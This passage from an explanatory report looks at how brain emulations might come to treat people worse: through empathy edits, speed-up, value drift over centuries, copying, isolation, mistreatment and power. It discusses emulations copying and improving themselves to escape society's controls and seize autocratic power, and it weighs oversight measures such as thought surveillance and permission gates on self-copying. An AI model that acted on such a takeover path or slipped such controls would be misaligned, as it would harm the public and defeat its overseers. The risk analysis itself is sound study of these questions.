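Human medical staff do something similar without any editing. In 2007 Yawei Cheng and colleagues showed films of needles entering skin to 14 acupuncturists and 14 other people. The films activated the insula and cingulate in the other people, but not noticeably in the acupuncturists. This doesn't necessarily mean that acupuncturists care less about their patients. If empathic concern can continue without much affect sharing, the emulated nurse could feel less distress and still want its patients to recover. But it might reduce both its distress and its concern, either because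 it didn't know the difference or because the same circuit produced them.

A caring emulation would have a reason to refuse any edit that reduced its concern, since the people in its care would suffer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, illustrates this with Gandhi, who would turn down a pill that made him want to kill people. But a series of small edits can overcome the refusal. In 2012 the blogger Scott Alexander imagined Gandhi being offered a million dollars to take a pill that would make him just 1 per cent more willing to murder. He might accept, planning to give the money to charity. Each pill would then make the next one easier to accept. Alexander's solution is for Gandhi to choose a limit in advance and arrange for someone else to enforce it. An emulation could likewise give a friend control over the settings for its concern.

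### Consent and identity

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in 2008 that technology was making it easier for a few people to cause enormous harm, and that humanity should therefore look for ways, including biological ones, to improve people's morals. The argument is stronger for emulations, because a single cruel one could be copied a million times. An edit that removed only the enjoyment of others' suffering might also seem to take away little worth keeping. The philosopher John Harris objected that people need the freedom to do wrong for their good behaviour to have any moral value. His objection is serious if an edit makes cruelty impossible, but weaker if it only makes cruelty less enjoyable, since kind people already have little desire to be cruel and nobody thinks they are less free.

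Consent is a harder problem, because a source person might sign a contract agreeing to later edits, but the emulation would have to live with them. Feygin and colleagues raise the same problem about work, and ask whether a contract can bind an emulation that never signed it. The emulation could itself consent before an edit, but its approval afterwards would mean little, because it might be just as pleased if the engineers had made it enjoy cruelty.

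Doctors faced a version of this problem with a man of 62 who had Parkinson's disease, a case Albert Leentjens and colleagues described in 2004. His brain stimulator let him move but also made him manic, and he ran up large debts. With it off, he could think clearly but was bedridden. His doctors switched it off to ask him what he wanted, and he chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital. They trusted that decision, although he would be manic again while living with it.

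A large enough change of character might also make an emulation a different person. Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols asked 248 relatives of people with degenerative diseases whether the patient still seemed like the same person. Changes in moral character mattered more than memory loss, and relatives of people with frontotemporal dementia saw the greatest change in identity. An emulation that kept all its memories but lost its cruelty might therefore seem to its family like someone new. But Kevin Tobia found that people are more likely to say someone has become a different person when a kind man turns cruel than when a cruel man turns kind. This may only show that people prefer to think of goodness as someone's true self, and it doesn't justify engineers in editing an emulation to make it kinder.

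An emulation could have a copy of itself edited, spend a month with the copy and then decide whether to accept the same edit. No patient has ever been able to give this kind of informed consent. But the copy would have to live with an untested change to its character, and if the original disliked the result, somebody would have to decide what to do with the copy.

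## What very large compute changes

If an emulation's owner moved it to a computer with ten times as many chips, but left the model unchanged and ran it at the same speed, the extra chips would be idle most of the time and the emulation would go on liking and resenting the same people. Its motives depend on the model, its starting state and its inputs, and the move would change none of these.

When engineers rewrite simulation software, they check whether the new version behaves like the old one. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) compares old and new versions of a simulation program using a model of 32 visual areas in a macaque's cortex. The model's activity varies a good deal from run to run, but its overall firing statistics were compatible between the two versions. An emulation's moods might likewise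 differ between runs while its character stayed the same.

Extra compute could change how an emulation treats people if the owner used it to simulate the brain in finer detail, run it faster, make more copies or enlarge the mind. How much the owner could do of any of these depends on how much compute a single emulation needs.

### What one emulation needs

Nobody knows how much biological detail an emulation needs, so estimates of the compute required vary widely. Zanichelli and colleagues quote the 2008 roadmap's range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations per second. The table shows their own estimate for a moderately detailed human model and the sceptical 2026 memo's revision of it.

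| | Zanichelli and colleagues | The 2026 memo |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | About 10¹⁹ | 3 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ |
| Memory | 1 to 3 petabytes | 1 to 3.5 petabytes |
| Chips (equivalent to Nvidia's H100) | A large AI cluster | 10,000 to 40,000 |
| Cost per hour | No estimate | $20,000 to $80,000 |
| Highest speed | Human speed | About 5 times human speed |

The memo's figure for operations is lower, even though it includes learning rules that Zanichelli and colleagues leave out, because the memo assumes a program that updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it. Neurons in the cortex fire only a few times a second, so a program that recalculates every synapse every tenth of a millisecond does nearly all of those calculations when no spike has arrived. Neither estimate includes neuromodulators. An emulation built to these specifications might be unable to stay angry, like the mice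 that lacked receptors for oxytocin and vasopressin.

Memory determines how many chips the emulation needs. The computer has to keep the state of more than a hundred trillion synapses where its processors can reach it quickly, and one H100 holds 80 gigabytes. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, simulated 86 billion simple neurons and 100 trillion unchanging synapses on a Chinese supercomputer. They needed at least 4,608 of its nodes, each a powerful computer, to fit the model in memory. They also describe saving memory by recreating synapses from a random-number formula whenever the computer needs them, which works because their model draws its synapses at random. An emulation would have to store its synapses because they hold the source person's memories and grudges.

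Communication between chips limits how fast the emulation can run. In a simple design, every chip must finish one step and receive the spikes from the others before it starts the next. Each step covers 100 microseconds of brain time, so at 5 times human speed it must finish within 20 microseconds. By the memo's estimate, calculating the neurons on each chip takes about 11 microseconds, which leaves about 9 for everything else. At 10 times human speed, the limit would be 10 microseconds, which is too short for the calculation alone. More chips would shorten the calculation, but they would also have to exchange more messages.

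At 100 times human speed, each step would have to finish in one microsecond, but a message takes 1.07 microseconds to make a single hop across the network that Feng and colleagues used. The messages also average only 357 bytes, while network links work best with several thousand bytes at a time. When Feng and colleagues simulated half a brain on 9,216 nodes, the efficiency was 93 per cent. On twice as many nodes, it fell to 71 per cent because the processors had to wait for messages.

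Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, uses a formula called Amdahl's law to explain why extra processors may not make a mind much faster. If a fraction f of the work can be divided among n processors, the speed-up over one processor is

1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

If 95 per cent of the work can be split among processors, a thousand processors will finish it 19.6 times faster than one, and adding more can never make it more than 20 times faster.

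Better hardware or programs might loosen these limits. Real spikes take time to travel along nerve fibres, and in Feng and colleagues' model the average delay is about 76 steps, so most messages don't have to arrive by the next step. But the largest simulations so far have run much more slowly than a brain. The macaque model took about 15 seconds to simulate one second, and the 2024 simulation at Fudan University ran at about 1/120 of human speed. Running an emulation at a thousand times human speed would require a different kind of computer from any that exists.

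### Finer detail

A more detailed model should be closer to its source person, so it would be kinder only if that person was kind. For example, if a crude model of a bad-tempered person left out the slow chemistry that sustains anger, adding that chemistry would restore the bad temper.

Compute also can't recover what a scan missed. With a bigger computer, researchers could try more guesses about where an unstained receptor was, but they still couldn't tell which guess was right for that person.

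Very large compute might help more with the learning rules, where small errors could slowly turn an emulation against people. Engineers could simulate the molecules in a synapse and see how its strength changes, instead of growing neurons in a dish and measuring them. The memo describes a simulation of one dendritic spine, the tiny bump on a neuron that receives a synapse. Simulating ten seconds took roughly ten days on one computer, with only one of the chemical pathways involved included. Experiments on real neurons are still thousands of times cheaper per measurement, but simulation has more room to improve.

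### A world in slow motion

Subjective time is time as the emulation lives through it, equal to clock time multiplied by its speed.

| Speed compared with a human brain | How long a ten-second reply seems | How long a clock year seems |
|---|---|---|
| 1/120 | 0.08 seconds | 3 days |
| 5 | 50 seconds | 5 years |
| 1,000 | 2 hours 47 minutes | 1,000 years |

For an emulation running at 5 times human speed, talking to people would be like exchanging text messages with someone who types slowly. At 1,000 times, a daily phone call from a daughter would seem to come every two years and nine months. Hanson pointed out in his 1994 Extropy article that the world, including computers, would seem sluggish to a fast emulation. He calculated that an artificial body able to keep up with a mind running 260 times faster than ours would be about 7 millimetres tall, so people would seem enormous and almost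 motionless to the emulation.

An emulation running much faster than humans might feel less empathy for them because it would miss the cues that trigger empathy. In Byrnes's hypothesis, innate detectors respond to faces, voices and human movement, and a quick jump in arousal strengthens the reaction. Evolution presumably tuned these detectors to people moving at human speed. To an emulation running 1,000 times faster, a face that takes half a second to crumple would seem to take more than eight minutes. A voice with a pitch of 200 cycles per second would drop to one cycle every five seconds, far too low to hear. The emulation could still work out that the person was upset, but it might feel very little. This is an untested inference from an unproven hypothesis.

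A fast emulation would see people in slow motion, which could also make them seem more hostile than they are, since it could make a careless remark seem deliberate. In 2016 Eugene Caruso and colleagues showed volunteers a video of a shooting during an attempted robbery. Those who saw it in slow motion were more likely to think the robber had meant to kill, apparently because he seemed to have had longer to think.

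A fast emulation would also experience long gaps between contacts with people, which could weaken its attachment to them. Sam Roberts and Robin Dunbar followed about 30 British students for 18 months as they left school, and found that closeness to friends declined when contact did, while closeness to relatives held up better. A fast emulation might therefore stay attached to its family for longer than to its friends, although nobody has experienced centuries of so little contact.

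Most of this is avoidable. Operators could record a person's face and voice and play them back at the emulation's speed. They could also pause the emulation until each reply arrived, so that answers seemed immediate, but they would then lose much of the benefit of running it fast. Hanson expected fast emulations to form communities that ran at a common speed. Members could read each other's faces normally, and their sympathy for each other might survive intact even as their sympathy for everyone else faded.

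### Centuries of experience

A copy of a generous person should still be generous a minute after it starts. That is weak evidence of what it will be like after 500 years, because its learning rules keep changing the emulated brain and no human has lived to 130.

Personality can change a good deal within an ordinary lifetime. In 1950 Scottish teachers rated more than 1,200 pupils of about 14 on six characteristics, including conscientiousness and stability of moods. Mathew Harris and colleagues traced 174 of them at 77 and asked them, and people who knew them, for new ratings. These did not correlate significantly with the teachers' ratings. Different people made the two sets of ratings, which would hide some real stability. A more complex analysis that allowed for this found that only stability of moods, and perhaps conscientiousness, had persisted.

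Whether such changes add up over centuries depends on whether anything pulls them back. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an emulation's average friend-or-enemy value for strangers starts at +0.4, and experience shifts it up or down at random by about 0.02 a year. After n years the typical drift is

0.02 × √n

The typical drift is 0.14 after 50 years and 0.63 after 1,000. After 50 years, about one emulation in 400 would be below zero, meaning that it would enjoy strangers' misfortunes. After 1,000 years, about one in four would. If the innate drives instead undo 5 per cent of the accumulated drift each year, the typical drift levels off at about 0.06, and almost none of the emulations ever drop below zero. The Scottish study can't show which of these is closer to the truth, and nobody has data on longer periods.

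An emulation that wanted to protect its values could save a copy of itself every ten years, ask the old copies what they thought of its recent decisions, and give them the power to restore an earlier version. Hanson thought owners might also go back to younger backups for their own reasons, because he suspected that emulations might go mad after a few hundred or thousand subjective years, or gradually lose the ability to learn.

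These safeguards have to be in place early, because an emulation that had slowly stopped caring about people would have no reason to want its old concern back and might regard its earlier copies as naive. The safeguards would also preserve bad values, so an emulation of an eighteenth-century slave owner that protected its values perfectly would still defend slavery today.

### Copies of the same person

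Running more copies of a cruel emulation multiplies the harm they can do, even though each copy is no crueller. Cost would limit the number of copies for now. All the AI chips likely to exist at the end of 2027 could run about 5,000 emulations, by the memo's estimate. If computing became much cheaper, there might be millions of copies of one person, and how they treated each other would matter a great deal.

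Hanson expected some families of copies to be very loyal and others to fight constantly. Two copies would have plenty to fight over. In his example, a lawyer agrees to be copied. The original keeps her job, her husband and a painting she owns, while the copy starts with nothing. But the copy remembers marrying the same man and loves him just as much, and she would compete with the original for legal work.

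Identical twins are the nearest comparison to copies of an emulation. In 1999 Nancy Segal and Scott Hershberger had pairs of twins play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Identical twins cooperated more than fraternal twins. Segal had also found that identical twins grieved more for a dead twin than fraternal twins did. This suggests that copies would often be close. But twins grow up knowing that they are separate people, and they don't have to settle which of them keeps a shared spouse, as copies of a married person might.

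Copies of an emulation probably wouldn't treat each other as themselves for long. One copy's brain receives no pain signals when another is hurt, so it would react as it would to another person's pain. Someone who disliked themselves might dislike their copies too.

Just after copying, though, two copies might cooperate without any affection. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both cheat. If they are so alike that they are sure to make the same choice, even a spiteful copy would earn more by cooperating. This reasoning weakens as their experiences diverge. At 1,000 times human speed, two copies kept apart for one day of ordinary time would each have nearly three years of separate experience. Sotala thinks emulations might cooperate no better than people do, so a large family of copies could be weaker than you would expect from its size.

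### Enlarging a mind

If extra processors can't make an emulation much faster, they might still increase its mental capacity. Sotala suggests that they could act as a larger working memory, letting the emulation follow several trains of thought at once and weigh more considerations before it decides. In principle, this could help it keep in mind everyone a decision would hurt.

Yudkowsky argued in a 2009 essay that adding to a human brain would be much more dangerous than it sounds. Evolution adapted each part of the brain to work with the other parts as they are, and tested the result many times, but only within a narrow range of conditions. A brain can fail badly outside that range, and a slight chemical imbalance may be enough to cause psychosis. One enlargement might work, but each further change would have to work with all the earlier ones, in a brain already further from anything evolution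 had tested.

His main example is Williams syndrome, which is caused by a small missing piece of chromosome 7. Children with it are extremely sociable and lack the usual fear of strangers. They often talk well but struggle with arithmetic and shapes. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon suggested that their frontal cortex is close to normal size while the back of the cortex is smaller, so signals from the front, including some social emotions, have too much influence. On this account, changing a brain's proportions can change how someone feels about other people, even if no part is larger than normal. However, the missing piece contains more than 20 genes, which affect much more than the brain's proportions.

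If Byrnes's hypothesis is right, the change could go the other way in an emulation. Tom's feeling for Ruth depends on a predictor that has learned which patterns in his cortex go with distress. If engineers added a large new area of cortex, it might represent her troubles in patterns the predictor had not been trained on. Tom would then understand her better but feel less for her, at least until the predictor learned the new patterns.

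The opposing hope is to enlarge the mind gradually and test every step. Ordinary learning changes the brain's proportions. Part of the hippocampus grows in trainee London taxi drivers who manage to memorise the city's streets, and nobody has reported that this makes them callous. Healthy adults' brains also differ considerably in size. An emulation could make a copy of itself, enlarge the copy slightly, compare it with the original and undo the change if something was wrong. Sotala imagines thousands or even millions of copies trying different changes, with long tests to catch problems that appear slowly.

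Long tests are expensive, however. To catch a change of character that takes 20 years to appear, testers have to run a copy through 20 years of its own life. At 5 times human speed that takes four years, and at $40,000 an hour it costs about $1.4 billion per copy. Nobody would test thousands of enlargements that way, and a shorter test could miss the slow loss of concern that people should worry about. It would be safer to leave the emulated brain alone and give it better tools, such as an ordinary program that does its arithmetic.

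### Whether intelligence brings concern

Even if an enlargement worked, it might improve an emulation's understanding of people without making it care about them any more. In humans, intelligence is modestly related to perspective-taking. Crystal Baker and colleagues pooled studies of a test in which people judge emotions from photographs of eyes, and found that scores had a correlation of 0.24 with intelligence.

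Intelligence is less clearly connected with concern for others. Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues pooled 48 samples and found that intelligence was almost uncorrelated with psychopathy, Machiavellianism or narcissism. Thomas Frisell and colleagues studied about 700,000 Swedish men and found that those who scored higher on the army's intelligence test were less likely to have been convicted of a violent crime (a correlation of −0.19). The higher scorers may have been kinder, but they may also have had more to lose or been better at avoiding arrest.

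In 2018, Armin Falk and colleagues published a survey of 80,000 people in 76 countries. People who rated themselves as better at mathematics were slightly more altruistic and trusting, but also slightly more willing to punish unfair treatment even if doing so left them worse off. Self-rated mathematical skill is a rough measure of intelligence, and the differences were small, but the result gives no reason to expect a more intelligent emulation to be less vengeful.

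All of these people were within the normal human range. A mind far beyond it might still care about people, since parents are far more intelligent than their newborn babies and usually love them. Some writers expect such a mind to care about people as little as people care about insects. Parental love depends on innate drives, and an enlarged emulation would keep it only if those drives still worked in the larger brain.

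## How isolation, mistreatment and power would act on an emulation

A perfect copy could still come to treat others worse after it started running, because the people running it would control nearly everything that happened to it. They could leave it alone for months, make it work without a break, lie to it about where it was, or put it in charge of other people. All of these can change how living people treat others, though some of the effects are smaller or less certain than people commonly think.

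### Isolation

A few hours alone mostly make people want company. In *Acute social isolation evokes midbrain craving responses similar to hunger* (2020), Tomova, Wang and colleagues had 40 healthy adults spend ten hours alone, without email, social media or novels. On another day, the same people went ten hours without food. After the day alone, 36 of them felt lonelier. On average, participants rated their craving for company after isolation at 66 out of 100 and their craving for food after the fast at 80.

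The researchers then scanned them as they looked at pictures of their favourite foods and social activities, and of flowers. Pictures of food excite a dopamine-producing part of the midbrain in hungry people, and the team expected social pictures to do the same in lonely ones. When they defined the region by anatomy, its response to social pictures was not significantly higher after isolation than after fasting. The response was higher after isolation when they used a separate task to pick out the parts of the midbrain that responded most to novelty and the chance of winning money. Even there, it was not significantly higher than on an ordinary day. The scans therefore only partly support the popular summary that loneliness looks like hunger in the brain, but people's own reports of craving are clear. *Homeostatic Regulation of Energetic Arousal During Acute Social Isolation* describes a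 later study in which loneliness and the desire for contact also rose with the hours people spent alone.

Long isolation can have the opposite effect. Zelikowsky, Hui and colleagues (2018), in *The neuropeptide Tac2 controls a distributed brain state*, kept male mice alone for two weeks and then put a submissive stranger in each cage. The isolated mice attacked the stranger much more than group-housed mice did, and stayed frozen with fear after a threat had gone. A single day alone had neither effect.

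During the two weeks, a gene called Tac2, which cells use to make a neuropeptide called neurokinin B, became more active in much of the brain. In three areas, including part of the hypothalamus, its activity rose about three- to eightfold. Isolated mice attacked much less if they received osanetant, a drug that blocks the receptor for neurokinin B, 20 minutes before the test. Mice that received the drug every day during isolation did not become aggressive. They could return to their old cagemates without fighting, while untreated mice attacked theirs. The drug did not reduce the aggression that male mice develop after sexual experience, so it wasn't simply making them placid.

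Zelikowsky and colleagues also produced the aggression without isolating the mice. They made group-housed mice produce extra Tac2 and artificially activated the cells that contain it, and the mice behaved as if they had lived alone. Neither change was enough by itself. Most of these experiments used only six to eight mice per group, but their results agree well. *Co-release of opposing signaling molecules controls the escalation and release of aggression* (Gatlin, Gagon and colleagues, 2025) has since found that isolation makes female mice more aggressive too.

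Zelikowsky told Caltech that humans have a similar Tac2 system, but nobody has shown that it makes lonely people hostile. If it does, the effect on an emulation would depend on how much biology the model included. A model that kept the activity of every gene fixed might never turn aggressive in isolation, even if the person it was copied from would have. In a more detailed model, the operators could keep the emulation peaceful by blocking one receptor. It might still be lonely, since the mouse experiments don't show whether blocking the receptor makes isolation less unpleasant.

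The closest human comparison to an isolated emulation is a prisoner in solitary confinement, who usually spends 22 to 24 hours a day in a cell. *Shedding Light on "the Hole"* (Luigi, Dellazizzo and colleagues, 2020) pooled studies comparing these prisoners with others, and found that those who had been in solitary scored 0.38 standard deviations higher for hostility and aggression. With that difference, a randomly chosen prisoner who had been in solitary would score higher than a randomly chosen prisoner who had not about 61 per cent of the time. The result comes from only four measurements, covering 4,469 people.

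Prisons don't choose people for solitary at random, and some of these prisoners were there because they had already been violent. *Association between mental illness and disciplinary confinement* (Giguère, Dellazizzo and colleagues, 2025) found that prisoners with a personality disorder had 66 per cent higher odds of disciplinary confinement. Studies of whether solitary worsens later behaviour have reached different results. *Exploring the effect of exposure to short-term solitary confinement* (Morris, 2016) studied 3,808 violent prisoners and compared those sent to solitary for their first violent offence with similar prisoners who were not. A short stay made no difference to later misconduct. But *The Long-Term Consequences of Solitary Confinement* (Wildeman and Andersen, 2019) found in Danish records that convictions rose markedly more among prisoners who had been in restrictive housing.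 Those prisoners were also less likely to find work afterwards, which could explain some of the convictions.

Being alone may not be the main cause of the hostility. Luigi and colleagues suggest that solitary confinement makes people feel unjustly treated, and that the guards' attitudes may trouble them as much as the isolation does. Someone who chooses to sail round the world alone has nobody to blame for the isolation, even though they have less human contact than many of these prisoners.

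An emulation could end up alone without anyone intending it. If it ran at five times human speed and its operators went home at 5 p.m. on Friday, more than 13 days would pass for it before they came back on Monday morning. Nobody knows how two weeks of isolation for a mouse compare with two weeks for a person.

### Mistreatment and the making of enemies

Byrnes hypothesizes that people come to see someone as an enemy partly because bad things keep happening when that person is around. An emulation's operators would be around for almost everything that happened to it. If a company made an emulation of a tax accountant called Walter work 16 hours a day and punished him when he stopped, he would learn to associate its staff with exhaustion and fear.

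A deleted copy can't resent what was done to it. But if Walter learns that the company has deleted 300 earlier copies of him, he has good reason to fear the staff, even if they have always been polite.

The company might also start Walter from the same saved state every morning, so that he does the same tax return 10,000 times and each time believes it is the first. He would not become more bitter, because a complete reset removes everything he has learned since that state was saved. Erasing only his memories of the day might not prevent bitterness. Boswell, the man with severe amnesia, learned whom to like without remembering them, which suggests that Walter could forget what the staff had done and still dislike them.

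Deception may do the most lasting damage. If the company tests Walter covertly, as OpenMind tests Emma, and he discovers it, he can no longer trust that any kindness is sincere. Under the learning rule from the discussion of testing, the value of a colleague who was pleasant in seven encounters out of ten settled at +0.40. If Walter learns only half as much from each pleasant encounter, because it might be another test, the value settles at about +0.08, leaving him almost indifferent to a colleague who is as pleasant as before.

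His hostility could also spread from the staff to people in general. Suppose that he keeps one value for all humans, and that 90 per cent of his encounters with staff are bad and 90 per cent of those with everyone else are good. If he meets only staff, the value settles at −0.80. If outsiders account for 30 per cent of his encounters, it settles at −0.32, and if they account for 60 per cent, at +0.16. In this example, he would need a busy social life outside the company, not just a few good friends, to cancel out the mistreatment. But most people distinguish between individuals, which should limit the spread.

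People's responses to being hurt vary much more than this rule allows. In 2008 Kevin Carlsmith, Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert gave some students a chance to punish a cheat in a money game. The students expected revenge to make them feel better, but those who punished the cheat felt worse afterwards than those who had no chance to, apparently because they kept thinking about the cheat. Mario Gollwitzer and colleagues later found that revenge satisfied people mainly when the offender showed that they understood the reason for it. An emulation that took revenge on someone who never understood the reason might therefore stay angry.

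Humiliation doesn't reliably lead to violence. In 2008 Jeremy Ginges and Scott Atran reported that Palestinians who felt more humiliated by the Israeli occupation were less likely to support suicide attacks, but those who felt more humiliated by proposed peace deals were also less likely to support them. Ginges and Atran concluded that humiliation makes people less inclined to act at all. A humiliated emulation might look calm and obedient to its operators while becoming harder to reconcile with.

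Trauma is more clearly linked to anger. Ulrich Orth and Elias Wieland pooled 39 studies of people who had experienced trauma, and found that those with more symptoms of post-traumatic stress were considerably angrier and more hostile. But most people who suffer do not become violent. Cathy Spatz Widom followed 908 children whom courts had found to be abused or neglected, and 667 similar children with no such record. By their early thirties, 18 per cent of the abused or neglected group had been arrested for a violent crime, compared with 14 per cent of the others.

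Some people become kinder after suffering, which the psychologist Ervin Staub called "altruism born of suffering." Daniel Lim and David DeSteno found that people who had been through more severe adversity tended to report more empathy, which was linked to greater compassion and more giving to charity. In 2016 Michal Bauer and colleagues reviewed nearly 20 studies of war, covering more than 40 countries, and found that people who had experienced more violence were usually more active in their communities and cooperated more. The extra cooperation was mostly local and may not extend to the enemy. An emulation that had suffered might likewise become more devoted to other emulations without becoming friendlier to humans.

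Hatred would be an emulation's ruling motive if the emulation regularly gave up other things it wanted in order to hurt its operators, rather than just getting angry when someone mentioned them. That seems most likely if the mistreatment continues or could start again at any time, because the emulation would then have no safe period in which to learn anything better about the operators. It would also have to believe that they meant to harm it and would not stop. Hatred would be more likely to dominate if the emulation had nobody else to love, since few other motives would compete with it. The emulation's synapses would also have to be able to change, or it could not form a new grudge.

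History gives some support to the point about continuing threat. After slavery ended in the United States in 1865, the four million formerly enslaved people did not take mass revenge on their former owners. In Haiti, formerly enslaved people killed most of the remaining French colonists in 1804, on the orders of Jean-Jacques Dessalines. They had just fought off an army sent by Napoleon and knew that France had restored slavery in Guadeloupe. The two countries differed in many other ways, including who held power afterwards, so the comparison is only suggestive.

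Apologies and compensation can help. Michael McCullough and colleagues followed more than 300 people who had recently been hurt by someone close to them, and found that they forgave more readily when the offender made amends. The victims came to see the offender as more valuable to them and less likely to hurt them again. An operator who apologised to Walter but kept the power to delete him would probably achieve only part of this effect.

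### Power

An emulation could be dangerous without hating anyone. Roger Dearnaley, who writes about AI alignment, argues in *3. Uploading* (2023) that even good people would be unsafe with superhuman abilities. He defines a fully aligned mind as one that wants only what is best for the people it serves. No human, not even a devoted parent, meets that standard, so an emulation wouldn't either.

Societies control criminals with police, courts and locks, which work because criminals are not vastly more capable than everyone else. An emulation that could speed itself up, copy itself and improve its own mind might escape such controls. Dearnaley thinks a psychopath with even slightly superhuman abilities would be like the evil genius of fiction, and that a very moral person might become an autocrat who managed everybody's lives for their own good. Emulations would also compete, so one with Stalin's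 morals could defeat kinder ones by improving itself faster. He considers uploading more dangerous than AI, and thinks it would be safe only if a well-aligned AI, at least twice as intelligent as the smartest emulation, enforced the law.

*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* is more hopeful, and discusses whether an emulation that came from a human would be easier to trust than a language model. One participant points out that we know roughly how human minds work and what they look like when something is seriously wrong. Their failures are usually "human, all too human". This advantage depends on the emulation working like a person, not just behaving like one. A commenter on Dearnaley's essay adds that researchers could read and change every part of an emulated brain, and so might make it safer than an unfamiliar artificial network. The commenter admits that experimenting on a human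 mind in this way would be dystopian.

The disagreement is largely about how far power would change a person the project had chosen carefully. Psychologists have tried to measure this, with mixed results.

In the best-known brain experiment on power, Hogeveen, Inzlicht and Obhi (*Power changes how the brain responds to others*, 2014) asked people to write about a time they had power over someone, a time someone had power over them, or what they did the day before. Everyone then watched a video of a hand squeezing a rubber ball while the researchers used magnetic pulses to the brain to measure how strongly each person's motor system responded to the movement. People who had written about having power responded less than those who had written about lacking it.

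Responding less to a hand squeezing a ball is very different from ceasing to care about people. Inzlicht and Obhi themselves wrote in the New York Times that such a brief exercise could not fundamentally change anyone's capacity for empathy, and suggested that powerful people are just less motivated to use it. The experiment was also small, and The Varsity (2014), a Toronto student newspaper, reported a recommendation to repeat it with more people.

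Experiments of this kind have a poor record overall. In 2016 Charles Ebersole and colleagues repeated a well-known study in which remembering a time of power had seemed to make people worse at taking another person's point of view. They tested students at 20 universities and did not find the effect. Judith Hall and colleagues pooled 104 studies and found that people in higher positions were on average very slightly better at reading others, although the results varied widely. There is therefore little reason to expect power to make an emulation worse at taking another person's point of view.

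Experiments that give people real control over money are more worrying. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015), leaders decided how much to pay themselves and their followers. They could take more for themselves by choosing options that left the group as a whole with less. Among 478 participants, leaders were more corrupt when they had more followers and when they had more options. In a second experiment with 240 people, those who scored higher for honesty started out less corrupt, but PsyPost reports that honesty did not protect them from the effects of power over time.

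Other results suggest that character matters more than this. In 2012 Katherine DeCelles and colleagues found that power made people more selfish if being moral was not central to how they saw themselves, and less selfish if it was. Mead and colleagues (2018) found that power increased the exploitative side of narcissism in people with high testosterone. An emulation's testosterone level would depend partly on how its operators set its hormones. Peter Strelan and colleagues reported in 2014 that a brief feeling of power made people more vengeful if they usually lacked power, and less vengeful if they were used to it. That experiment relied partly on the same kind of memory exercise whose effects others have failed to replicate. If the result holds up, it would be especially risky to mistreat an emulation for years and then put it in charge of something.

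All of these studies were short and had limited stakes, and the participants knew they would soon go back to their normal lives. The studies can show that power pushes some people towards selfishness, but not how far it would push someone who had it for a century.

Autocrats who have held great power for decades are a poor sample of humanity, because most had to want power badly and defeat rivals to get it. Many gentler people would have refused or lost. Dearnaley concedes that autocrats are "possibly a biased sample". He also points out that dictators rarely retire, since they have made too many enemies to be safe afterwards, so some of their cruelty may come from their situation rather than their character.

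Hereditary monarchs are a somewhat fairer test, since they mostly gained power by birth. Ivan the Terrible became ruler of Moscow at three and grew up to terrorise his subjects. Pedro II became emperor of Brazil at five, reigned for 58 years with a reputation for mildness, and accepted his overthrow without a fight. But both had unusual childhoods, and Brazil had a parliament and a constitution. Monarchs also depended on soldiers and officials who could refuse to obey, whereas an emulation could use copies of itself for much of its work.

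The evidence therefore supports Dearnaley's caution better than his more confident predictions. A carefully chosen person might well stay decent, but a small chance of failure becomes serious when many people have the same opportunity. If 20 very different people each had an independent 3 per cent chance of becoming a tyrant, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46 per cent. Using copies of one well-tested person would avoid some of that risk, but if that person had a hidden flaw, every copy would have it.

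### Living conditions for an emulation

Company is the condition with the most evidence. An emulation should have friends who run at its speed, and regular contact with people who have no control over it. Prison reform is a rough guide to what happens when institutions reduce isolation. *We just needed to open the door* describes how North Dakota cut its use of solitary confinement by about 74 per cent between 2016 and 2020, after its officials saw how Norway runs its prisons. Violent rule-breaking fell at one of the two prisons with solitary units. The state changed several things at once and there was no comparison group, so something other than reduced isolation may have caused the improvement.

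Constant pain may reduce concern for others, and an emulation's operators could cause such pain by accident. They could also overlook its need for sleep, since a computer doesn't need any. In 2022 Eti Ben Simon and colleagues found that people were less willing to help others after a night without sleep. They also found, in a sample of more than three million charitable donations in the United States, that giving fell by about 10 per cent in the week when the clocks go forward and people lose an hour. A faithful emulation would presumably need sleep as its source person did, and an owner who cut its sleep to save money might get a less generous worker.

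An emulation should also have some say in how it runs, including its speed, its working hours, and whether anyone copies, edits or pauses it. Allan Lind and colleagues found in 1990 that people thought a decision was fairer if they could give their opinion on it, even after it was final. But people who learn that nobody ever acts on their opinion may become more resentful, so the emulation would have to make some of these choices itself. Bradley and Saad go further and argue against creating minds like Emma until people know how to treat them ethically.

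Limits on an emulation's power are harder to reconcile with treating it well. Dearnaley suggests that an emulation might have to give up its mental privacy in return for extra abilities, but constant surveillance of its thoughts would probably make it feel like a prisoner. Restricting what it can do would be less oppressive. For example, it might need permission from several other people before copying itself, increasing its speed or spending large sums. Dearnaley also proposes that all copies of a person share a single vote, so that nobody could win an election by copying themselves.

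The people who run emulations need limits too, because they would have more power over Walter than almost anyone has ever had over another person. They could hurt him, erase the evidence and start him again as if nothing had happened. If power corrupts leaders who only divide up money in a laboratory, it could easily corrupt the people who run Walter. Someone outside the company should be able to inspect its records, talk to Walter in private and stop the staff from mistreating him.
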